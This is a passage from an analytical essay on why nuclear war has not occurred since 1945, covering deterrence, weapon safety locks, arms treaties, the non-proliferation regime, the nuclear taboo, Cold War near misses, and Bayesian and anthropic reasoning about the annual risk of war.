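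The best evidence for this kind of deterrence is that American and Soviet leaders avoided open battle with each other for four decades, through serious crises over Berlin and Cuba. (Soviet pilots did fight American ones over Korea, but both governments kept quiet about it.) The timing fits less well, because the two countries had already been at peace for about 15 years before either had a force it could count on, and in the early 1950s the United States could have attacked with fairly little risk to its own cities. Nuclear weapons didn't reliably prevent attacks by weaker countries either. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

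Real arsenals were also less purely retaliatory than the theory required. In his 2007 introduction to *One World or None* for the Federation of American Scientists, Ivan Oelrich judged that the United States still deployed its forces for a disarming first strike on Russia's forces. Russia therefore kept thousands of warheads, hoping that perhaps scores would survive, and stood ready to launch them on warning of an attack. Under such a policy, a faulty radar can make *q* in the inequality appear to be 1.

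### Two blocs

Oelrich thought the "one great original weakness" of *One World or None* was that none of its contributors foresaw the division of the world into two blocs. The book seldom discusses Russia, usually does so with respect, and never treats it as a potential enemy. Its contributors therefore imagined deterrence to be "much less certain and powerful than it seems to have been" in the Cold War. The word "seems" is warranted because we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

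Deterrence is simpler with two nuclear powers, because each has one main rival and little doubt about who launched an attack. Two nuclear powers make one pair that could go to war, while five make ten and nine make 36. Each superpower also protected its allies, so West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons of their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons had a protector, which weakened the premise that sovereign states would race to arm. The two-power system also made past wars a poorer guide, since much of that record came from a Europe in which several great powers kept changing alliances.

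But the two-bloc world also produced the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and turned local wars from Korea to Angola into contests between the superpowers. The two-bloc world ended in 1991, and there has been no nuclear war in the 35 years since, although India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons in that time. The blocs may well have helped prevent nuclear war while they lasted, but they can't explain its absence since. Oelrich reprinted the scientists' 1946 work because he thought the world of 2007 was becoming more like the one they had pictured.

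### Locks and codes

The 1940s argument was mostly about governments that decide to fight. A nuclear war could also start because an officer acted without orders, or because a crash or fire set off a bomb and someone mistook it for an attack. As the United States spread its weapons over hundreds of bases, including allied bases in Europe, it needed more than written orders to prevent a war from starting in these ways.

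In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A weapon with such a lock will not arm without the right code. The armed forces also adopted a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one single-handed. Engineers later built safety into the electrical system. A "strong link" blocks current to the detonators until it receives a particular signal. A "weak link", a part the detonators need, is designed to fail early in a fire, so the bomb should be disabled before the heat can defeat the strong link. Since 1968 American designers have had to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident below one in a million.

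Nobody knows of any accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, which is decent evidence that these measures work. But crews handled nuclear weapons for years without most of these measures, and a lock can be installed but not used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that for years the code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. Britain never fitted coded locks to its submarine missiles, because it wanted the crews to be able to retaliate if London was destroyed. Brodie had wanted commanders to have similar authority for the same reason. Each safeguard against unauthorised use makes retaliation slightly less certain, so governments have to trade safety against the ability to retaliate.

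None of this restrains a leader who gives a valid order. Most recently, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, they agreed to this in Lima, at what was probably Biden's last meeting with Xi as president.

### The hotline and the arms treaties

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took most of a day to reach Kennedy in full. Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. In 1967 they exchanged about 20 messages over it during the Arab–Israeli war, partly to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing. The hotline was meant to keep a misunderstanding from growing into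 a war. It could therefore somewhat delay the war that advocates of world government expected sooner or later, though no one can identify a war that it prevented.

Arms treaties did more. Their main purpose is predictability, because a government that knows roughly what its rival will have in five years does not need to build for the worst case. Washington and Moscow were able to sign them, despite the failure of 1946–49, because two things had changed. First, satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so the United States could count missile silos without sending inspectors, and the treaties of 1972 forbade each country to interfere with the other's satellites. Second, neither country was disarming, and the hidden bombs that Dunn had worried about in 1946 would give little advantage against an enemy with thousands of warheads. Moderate limits were easier to agree on than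 abolition because they required much less trust.

Arms control weakened the premise about the arms race, but only late and in part. The world's nuclear weapons kept multiplying after the treaties of 1972 and reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Deep cuts came when the Cold War was already ending. Deudney calls the treaties and the settlement of those years a successful alternative experiment in world order, and blames their later unravelling on governments that failed to maintain them. A sceptic could answer that countries sign such treaties when relations are already improving. Both are probably right, since the treaties followed a thaw but also made it harder for each side to misread the other when the thaw ended.

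### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In exchange they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

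The system is a reduced version of what the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants rejected, with national plants and visiting inspectors. The inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements and try to notice in time if 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium goes missing. Either amount is roughly enough for one bomb. The consultants' doubts proved justified in Iraq, a member of the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had run a large secret programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In response, governments agreed in 1997 to give the agency wider powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

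Most sovereign states did not race to build nuclear weapons, contrary to the premise that they would. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Deudney notes that a large and growing number of countries could build nuclear weapons with reasonable effort but have renounced them.

How much of this is due to the treaty is disputed. Countries under American protection had less need for a bomb, and bombs remained expensive, as Orwell had predicted. The treaty probably helped by reassuring governments, which could give up the bomb more easily if they had some evidence that their neighbours were doing the same. The scientists of the 1940s had wanted international control to provide this reassurance, though the treaty exempted the countries with the largest arsenals from such control.

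### The norm against use

Fear of retaliation poorly explains why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945 against countries that had none. *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, examines this puzzle by comparing American decisions in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. Officials hardly debated whether to use the bomb in 1945, but by 1991 they hardly considered using it. Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed in between, a widely shared sense that a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons first.

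The best evidence for the taboo is that it annoyed officials who did not share it. In February 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged the National Security Council to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. President Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use them "exactly as you would use a bullet". Later, when some of his officials asked for more freedom to use nuclear weapons, he told them that world opinion made this a serious political problem. Officials would not have complained about the taboo if they had been inventing moral reasons for what they already wanted to do.

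If Tannenwald is right about the norm against using nuclear weapons, the premise that armed states eventually fight is compatible with a long absence of nuclear war, because states can fight without using every weapon they have. The norm doesn't guarantee restraint, but the United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam, and lost in Vietnam, without using nuclear weapons.

Governments also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Korea, American commanders saw few good targets and wanted to save their bombs for Europe, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated on behalf of its Chinese ally. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that officers he had asked to study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops found it would take a considerable number of weapons to damage a single division spread out in the desert. The public may also feel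 the taboo less than officials do. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians but avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo is probably real, but it has mostly constrained governments that had no pressing need to use the bomb.

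### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

In *The Power of Protest*, the historian Lawrence Wittner (2004) traces the norm to mass protest. He argues that governments at first saw nuclear weapons as useful additions to their strength, and that protest made them pull back. He writes that telling the story without the protesters would be like describing civil rights legislation without the civil rights movement.

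Deterrence leaves a good deal unexplained on this view. If nuclear weapons keep the peace by themselves, as Wittner asks in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, why do governments that have them worry about other countries getting them, or bother with missile defence? (A believer in deterrence could reply that it works well between a few careful governments but might not work between many.)

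Much of Wittner's evidence comes from officials who disliked the pressure. Wittner told Waging Nonviolence (2017) that Eisenhower's administration had never planned to stop nuclear testing, but protest pressured it into stopping in 1958 without a treaty. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had been brought to believe it was. Richard Nixon recalled that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused an uproar at home and abroad that damaged American foreign policy everywhere. His remark is especially good evidence because he had no wish to flatter protesters. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, said that no president who used the bomb in Vietnam could have hoped for his countrymen's support.

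Some of the people who campaigned against nuclear weapons had earlier demanded world government. Wittner (2009), *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, includes atomic scientists and advocates of world government in the first wave of protest, in the late 1940s. Norman Cousins, who had declared modern man obsolete in 1945, later founded and co-chaired SANE, an American group opposed to nuclear testing. Kennedy asked him to use a meeting with Khrushchev to help bring about a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one in 1963, banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

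In 1946 Einstein wrote that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". Nine years later he and Bertrand Russell signed a manifesto that called on people to "learn to think in a new way". Wittner credits the manifesto with helping to start the second, larger wave of protest, and traces Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" of the 1980s to it. Gorbachev said that his policy took account of anti-nuclear activists' conclusions. But the Soviet Union also had a failing economy and an enormous military budget, so he might have wanted arms cuts anyway.

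The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises a discussion of Wittner's work in which two commentators accepted his broad thesis but thought he overstated it. David Patterson, who had edited the State Department's historical records, said that most leaders were fairly pragmatic and that protest was one of several important influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, remembered responding to the movement daily but also trying to win over the same public. Wittner and Riveles disagreed about Reagan's "zero option", a proposal to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Wittner sees it as a concession to protest, while Riveles says the administration expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted to make its own missiles more acceptable. Riveles is probably right about the motive. But when Gorbachev accepted, the administration found that it could not withdraw an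 offer it had made to please the public. Kenneth Adelman, who ran Reagan's arms control agency, said they "had to take yes for an answer", and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty on those terms.

A sympathetic reviewer in New Politics raises the Cuban missile crisis as a harder case for Wittner. Kennedy insisted on keeping his offer to remove American missiles from Turkey secret, so Khrushchev had to accept public humiliation or risk war. That was reckless, and public opinion did not obviously restrain Kennedy.

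If Wittner is even partly right, the warnings of the 1940s helped to prevent the war they predicted. The absence of a nuclear war then wouldn't show that the people who feared one were foolish. It still counts against the claim that world government was necessary, because the protesters worked through the sovereign governments that Einstein and Reves thought could not be relied on. Wittner accepts part of the old argument, since he believes that governments left to themselves drift towards nuclear war and that the world needs stronger international authority in the long run. The first wave of protest had little direct effect. Wittner credits it with Truman's willingness to try the Baruch Plan, which failed.

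### Was a great war coming at all?

All these explanations assume that war would otherwise have been likely. The political scientist John Mueller denied this in a 1988 article, "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons", and in his book *Retreat from Doomsday* the following year. He argued that the countries that mattered after 1945 were mostly content with what they had, and that the Soviet Union wanted to spread its system through revolution and subversion rather than by attacking the United States. He also thought the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter another major war without nuclear weapons. Mueller wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is more frightening than one from the fifth floor, but a person who is at all satisfied with life will avoid both.

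Mueller thought that war between developed countries was disappearing as duelling and slavery had, which people once considered natural and later found ridiculous or disgusting. If he was right, the weakest premise of the 1940s argument was that armed sovereign states eventually fight, and the world needed neither a government nor a substitute for one.

One objection is that Europeans remembered the First World War just as vividly and fought another 21 years later. Mueller replied that hardly anyone except Hitler wanted the second war. That may be true, but then the memory of war offers little reassurance, because one leader can still start another. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, answered in the same journal issue that nuclear weapons made a real difference. Leaders sometimes start conventional wars because they hope to win quickly and with few losses, as Hitler did in France,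 but no leader can hope to do that against a country that can destroy his cities within the hour.

Mueller's case is strongest for western Europe, where a war between France and Germany has become hard to imagine for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. It is weaker for the Soviet Union and the United States. Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which has lasted more than four years, also counts against it, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now names the return of war between technologically advanced states as one of the main causes of insecurity.

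### The substitutes in 2026

Several of these restraints are weaker in 2026 than they were at the end of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for extensive reporting and verification, though Russia had suspended its part in this in 2023 (RUSI, *New START Expiry*, 2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. A few days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal,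 but China refuses to join disarmament talks while its arsenal is so much smaller.

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm institute, gives these estimates for January 2026:

| Nuclear warheads | Number |
|---|---|
| All, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
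| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100–2,200 |

The total number of warheads is about a sixth of the Cold War peak. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. The United States and Russia hold about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China has around 620 and is adding them faster than any other country, so the two-power contest is becoming a three-power one.

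Second-strike forces remain in place, and the United States, Russia and China are modernising theirs. The United States plans a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have forbidden it, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in which India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles. Deterrence did not prevent the fighting, but both governments took steps to keep it from escalating.

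The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. A separate treaty banning all nuclear tests has 179 ratifications but is still not in force 30 years after the United Nations adopted it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the largest nuclear powers' voluntary halt to testing, in place since the 1990s, is now also in doubt. But *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

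In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which grew out of the Chicago scientists' movement, set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites conflicts involving nuclear powers, the arms race and the end of New START, along with climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. The clock expresses a committee's judgement about all of these together, not the probability of nuclear war.

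On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan first said this in 1982, when protest against his arms build-up was near its height, and he and Gorbachev adopted it in 1985. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

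## Was it luck, and what do eighty years without nuclear war prove?

Deterrence, arms treaties and the norm against using nuclear weapons influence leaders who are deciding whether to attack. They offer much less protection against a submarine captain who thinks war has already started, or a bomb that falls out of a damaged aircraft. Details of several such incidents came out decades later, and many historians now think the world got through the Cold War partly by luck. If they are right, people in the 1940s who predicted a nuclear war may have judged the danger quite well, even though the war didn't happen.

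### B-59 in the Sargasso Sea

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The American navy hunted them. On the night of 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, one of them, B-59, had to surface among American destroyers and aircraft because its batteries were exhausted.

Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was on board and climbed the conning tower with the captain, Valentin Savitsky. He described the scene at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has published his talk in English. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinded the men with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. Arkhipov said that a captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine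 was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it.

The claim that Savitsky tried to use the nuclear torpedo comes mainly from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. Arkhipov did not say this himself. In Ketov's account, Savitsky believed that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop, recharged its batteries and slipped away the next day.

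Ketov was not on B-59, and the three B-59 officers whose accounts support his were not on the tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but he resented the press coverage and was defending the navy's reputation, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence against the story. The story is probably true in outline. It is less clear how close Savitsky came to firing, because according to Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed Ketov for the National Security Archive, two other officers would have had to confirm his order. Ketov did not describe a vote, although in the best-known version three officers vote on the launch and only Arkhipov refuses.

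Other things went wrong that day without orders from Kennedy or Khrushchev. The crew of the American destroyer Beale resented having to use harmless practice charges, so they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes that would hold the pins down until the grenades sank to the submarine's depth. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent up fighters to protect it without knowing that the fighters carried nuclear missiles. Two Soviet generals in Cuba had another U-2 shot down on their own authority, which the Joint Chiefs took for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. The Joint Chiefs were also recommending air strikes and an invasion, unaware that 80 nuclear warheads for the missiles were already on the island, but Kennedy overruled them.

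### The alarm of September 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes another famous case. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were very bad, and the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe. Petrov's computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and didn't much trust the new system, so he told his superiors the alarm was false.

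Journalists often call Petrov the man who saved the world. Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), a research project run by Pavel Podvig, one of the three writers above, disputes this. The popular story assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, but Podvig argues that it had no such policy and that its geography would have made one impossible. Soviet forces expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever was left. In the 1980s they were moving towards launching while an attack was in progress, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

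Petrov was also several levels below anyone who could order a launch. At least three command centres above him would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If none had, the General Staff could at most have issued a "preliminary command", which readied the forces for a later order to launch.

There was still some danger. A Chatham House study notes that the preliminary command would have unlocked the system for transmitting a launch order. A government that had just taken this step, in a tense autumn, would have been more likely to misread later events. But several more things would have had to go wrong for war to follow, and as far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have prevented one. He made a good decision under pressure without knowing what a mistake would have led to.

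### Two bombs over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy became president, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Three of the eight men on board died.

One of the bombs came down on its parachute. As it fell from the disintegrating aircraft, the wreckage pulled out its arming rods, as a deliberate drop would have, and most of the arming sequence then ran as designed. When the bomb hit the ground, a sensor in its nose sent the signal to fire. It did not explode because one switch, which the crew controlled from inside the aircraft, was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a muddy field, where parts of it remain. Its switch showed "arm", apparently because the impact had turned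 it.

Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the safety of nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe, and that a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed it as the aircraft broke up. An explosion there would have been an appalling accident, but it would have led to nuclear war only if someone in Washington had mistaken it for an attack.

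### Luck or working safeguards?

In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) argue that historians and strategists underestimate how easily the Cuban crisis could have got out of control. They use counterfactuals, changing one plausible detail of the history and working out what would have followed. Such details are easy to find on B-59. Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the four submarines. If the signalling officer had been standing somewhere else, Savitsky might have been below, with the hatch shut, before anyone could tell him he was wrong.

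This is now close to the standard view of the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent books, finds that historians increasingly treat it as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives several reasons for the peaceful ending, including that neither leader wanted a war and what Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, called "plain dumb luck". A 2014 Chatham House study of a longer list of incidents also concluded that the world had been lucky. It found that in several of them, individuals had prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions.

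The sceptics reply that these stories leave out the system's other safeguards. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed several dozen crises and technical incidents in 2017 and concluded that none had come close to nuclear war. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. On this view, one safeguard often fails, which is why the system was designed with others, including the switch at Goldsboro and the officers above Petrov.

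I don't think either side can be right about every case, because the three incidents above differ. In 1983 several safeguards remained, so Podvig's account is more convincing than the popular one. At Goldsboro a safeguard worked, but it was the last one. On B-59 the rule about confirming a launch might have stopped Savitsky, but exhausted men who thought they were under attack would have had to apply it. Instead, a blocked stairway and the right colleague stopped him.

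If there have been about two serious near misses every ten years since 1945, the world has been through about 16. If each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the annual risk was about 1%, and the chance of getting through all 16 without a nuclear war was about 44%. If each had a 0.5% chance, the annual risk was about 0.1%, and the chance of getting through them all was about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war would not be very surprising in either case.

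A longer list of near misses wouldn't settle whether luck prevented nuclear war. Bennett, a political scientist, points out that existing lists are biased and incomplete because governments keep so many records secret. He thinks better lists could help establish a minimum level of risk. But a sceptic could take the same lists as evidence that the risk is lower, since something prevented a war each time.

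### What 81 years can rule out

The absence of a nuclear war is evidence about the annual risk of one. A person in August 1945 who had no idea whether that risk was 10%, 1% or 0.1% might give each figure a one-third chance of being correct. To apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence, the person would multiply each starting belief by the probability of getting through 81 years without nuclear war if that risk were the true one, then divide each result by the total so that the new beliefs add up to 100%.

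The probability of getting through comes from the formula for accumulated risk, (1 − *h*)^81:

| Annual risk | Belief in 1945 | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 92% | 68% |

Eighty years without nuclear war make an annual risk of 10% very unlikely. Even someone who was 90% confident of it in 1945, and split the rest evenly between the other two risk levels, should now give it less than 0.3%. This matters because, as Deudney writes, many people in the early nuclear age expected a nuclear war without a new world order and thought there was very little time to avert it. Szilard's guesses of 1947 implied an annual risk of at least 14%. If the risk had stayed at 14%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about one in 200,000.

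The evidence barely separates the other two risks, 0.1% and 1% a year. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are about twice as likely at the lower risk, which would not persuade anyone with good reason to believe the higher one. For the ratio to reach twenty to one, the period without nuclear war would have to last about 330 years from 1945, until roughly 2276. Yet the difference matters in practice, because the lower risk gives an 8% chance of nuclear war over the next 81 years and the higher one gives 56%.

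The three starting values are arbitrary. Without using any of them, we can say that a constant risk above 3.6% a year would have had a more than 95% chance of causing a nuclear war by now. For lower risks, the conclusion depends heavily on what one believed to begin with.

### If the risk was not constant

The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year and that each year's outcome was independent of the others. Neither assumption is realistic. The risk was higher in 1962 than in 1995, for example.

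Suppose that the annual risk of nuclear war was 10% until the Cuban missile crisis and only 0.1% afterwards, because governments were frightened into behaving better and built forces that could survive an attack. The chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 17% for the first 17 years and about 16% for the whole period to 2026, which is close to the chance of rolling a six with one die. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 therefore refutes the belief that a 10% annual risk would *persist* without a world government, but not the belief that the risk was that high when Szilard and Einstein were writing. Judging the second belief requires evidence from the period itself, including the near misses.

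Most of the danger may also have come in a few short episodes. According to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the true figure was one in three and no other year carried any risk, the average over 81 years would be 0.5% a year, even though all the danger fell within one fortnight. Such an average is little help in estimating next year's risk unless one knows whether a similar crisis is likely.

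The same problem arises in predicting the future. The long peace is a reasonable guide to the next few years if conditions in 2026 resemble those of the past few decades, but a worse guide if three large arsenals without a treaty are a new situation.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers have a more radical objection to learning from survival. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back on it, so people will always find a history without one, however dangerous the world is. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2010 paper that it makes people underestimate the risk of anything that could have exterminated them. They called the histories that nobody could have observed the "anthropic shadow".

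In their supervolcano example, each of 100 inhabited planets has a 50% chance of a vast eruption in a given period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Fifty planets have an eruption, and life survives on five of them. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which five, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. If their inhabitants take one in eleven as the true rate, they will underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

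Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. Survival is more likely where eruptions are rare, so life's long survival is itself evidence that they are rare.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Life was about 280 times more likely to last that long if the chance was one in eleven. Given that it did last, finding exactly one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance was one in two. Together, these two facts favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1. The shadow makes no difference, because someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would reach exactly the same odds on whether its chance of heads was one in two or one in eleven.

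Thomas thinks the 2010 paper focuses on the second comparison and neglects the first. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose own species is in no danger of extinction. The Martian would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no selection effect can mislead her, and she can justifiably conclude that eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records has essentially the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion.

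Supporters of the shadow argument might compare survivors to a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes. He catches no small fish, but he can't infer anything from this about how many there are. Thomas answers that it depends on why the fisherman has that net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small ones. Thomas argues that the length of time life has lasted is informative in the same way.

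I find this persuasive, and the 2022 essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already reached a similar conclusion, although its writer acknowledged a high chance of having missed something. But Thomas's reply relies on a view about how people should treat the bare fact that they exist and are who they are, and he expects other philosophers to contest that view.

The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, because the effect depends on nobody being left to look back. A war in 1962 would have killed an enormous number of people, but very probably not everyone, and the survivors' descendants would know about it.

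Suppose the shadow argument is correct, and people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who might have been alive in 2026. Suppose also that a nuclear war would have left a third as many people as peace, which was Einstein's guess about the immediate survivors in 1945. Then only about 0.06% of those people would live in a history without a nuclear war if the annual risk were 10%, compared with 70% if it were 1% and 97% if it were 0.1%. Someone who started out thinking the three risks equally likely should now give them probabilities of 0.04%, 42% and 58%. Without the shadow argument, the probabilities would be 0.01%, 32% and 68%. Even if a war left only one person in a hundred, the 10% risk would have a probability of only about 1%. The shadow argument could make a forecast of early nuclear war credible only if the war would have killed practically everyone.

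### How the dated forecasts turned out

Einstein never named a year, so nobody can mark him right or wrong. Others did give time frames. Orwell's 1945 warning covered the next five years, which passed without a nuclear war. Szilard's longer estimate, fifteen years from 1947, ran out in 1962, also without a nuclear war, though the Cuban missile crisis made that year a dangerous one.

The most confident forecast came from the English novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow in 1960. According to the economist Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Nobody seemed to find this extravagant at the time. Schelling remarked that more than four times that long had since passed without a nuclear war.

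In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow said the choice was between accepting some restriction of nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and certain disaster. Without an agreement, he said, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He thought the bombs might explode through accident, folly or madness and that the cause did not matter, but he didn't say that there would be a war.

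I don't think the partial test ban of 1963 is a good defence of Snow, although it means that his condition was not strictly met. He called a test agreement only a token beginning, and the rest of what he feared went ahead. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the world's nuclear stockpile nearly doubled during the 1960s. Some bombs did go off in a sense, when American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in several of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

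Snow said that scientists knew this with "the certainty of statistical truth". He was wrong to attach a date, because his argument supported only "sooner or later". Being 99% sure of an explosion within ten years would require an annual risk of about 37%, and nothing in his argument supported that figure.

Schelling could not decide whether to call sixty years without nuclear use a stunning achievement or stunning good fortune. He gave much of the credit to the taboo, which he said strengthens with age. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another, as if those years were an investment that he would waste by using the bomb. Schelling doubted that the tradition would have impressed Nixon as much in 1970 if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. On this account, each year of restraint makes the next a little safer, so the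 risk is not constant, and the peace so far is more reassuring than the simple calculation implies. But a single use might either repel everyone and strengthen the taboo, or show that the weapons are useful and end it. Schelling admitted that we don't know which.

Forecasts that give a probability are harder to prove wrong. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 experts on national security and the spread of weapons. Their median estimate was a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years and 20% within ten. No attack had happened by 2015. That counts only slightly against the estimates, because an event with a 20% chance would not happen four times out of five.

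### What experts estimate now

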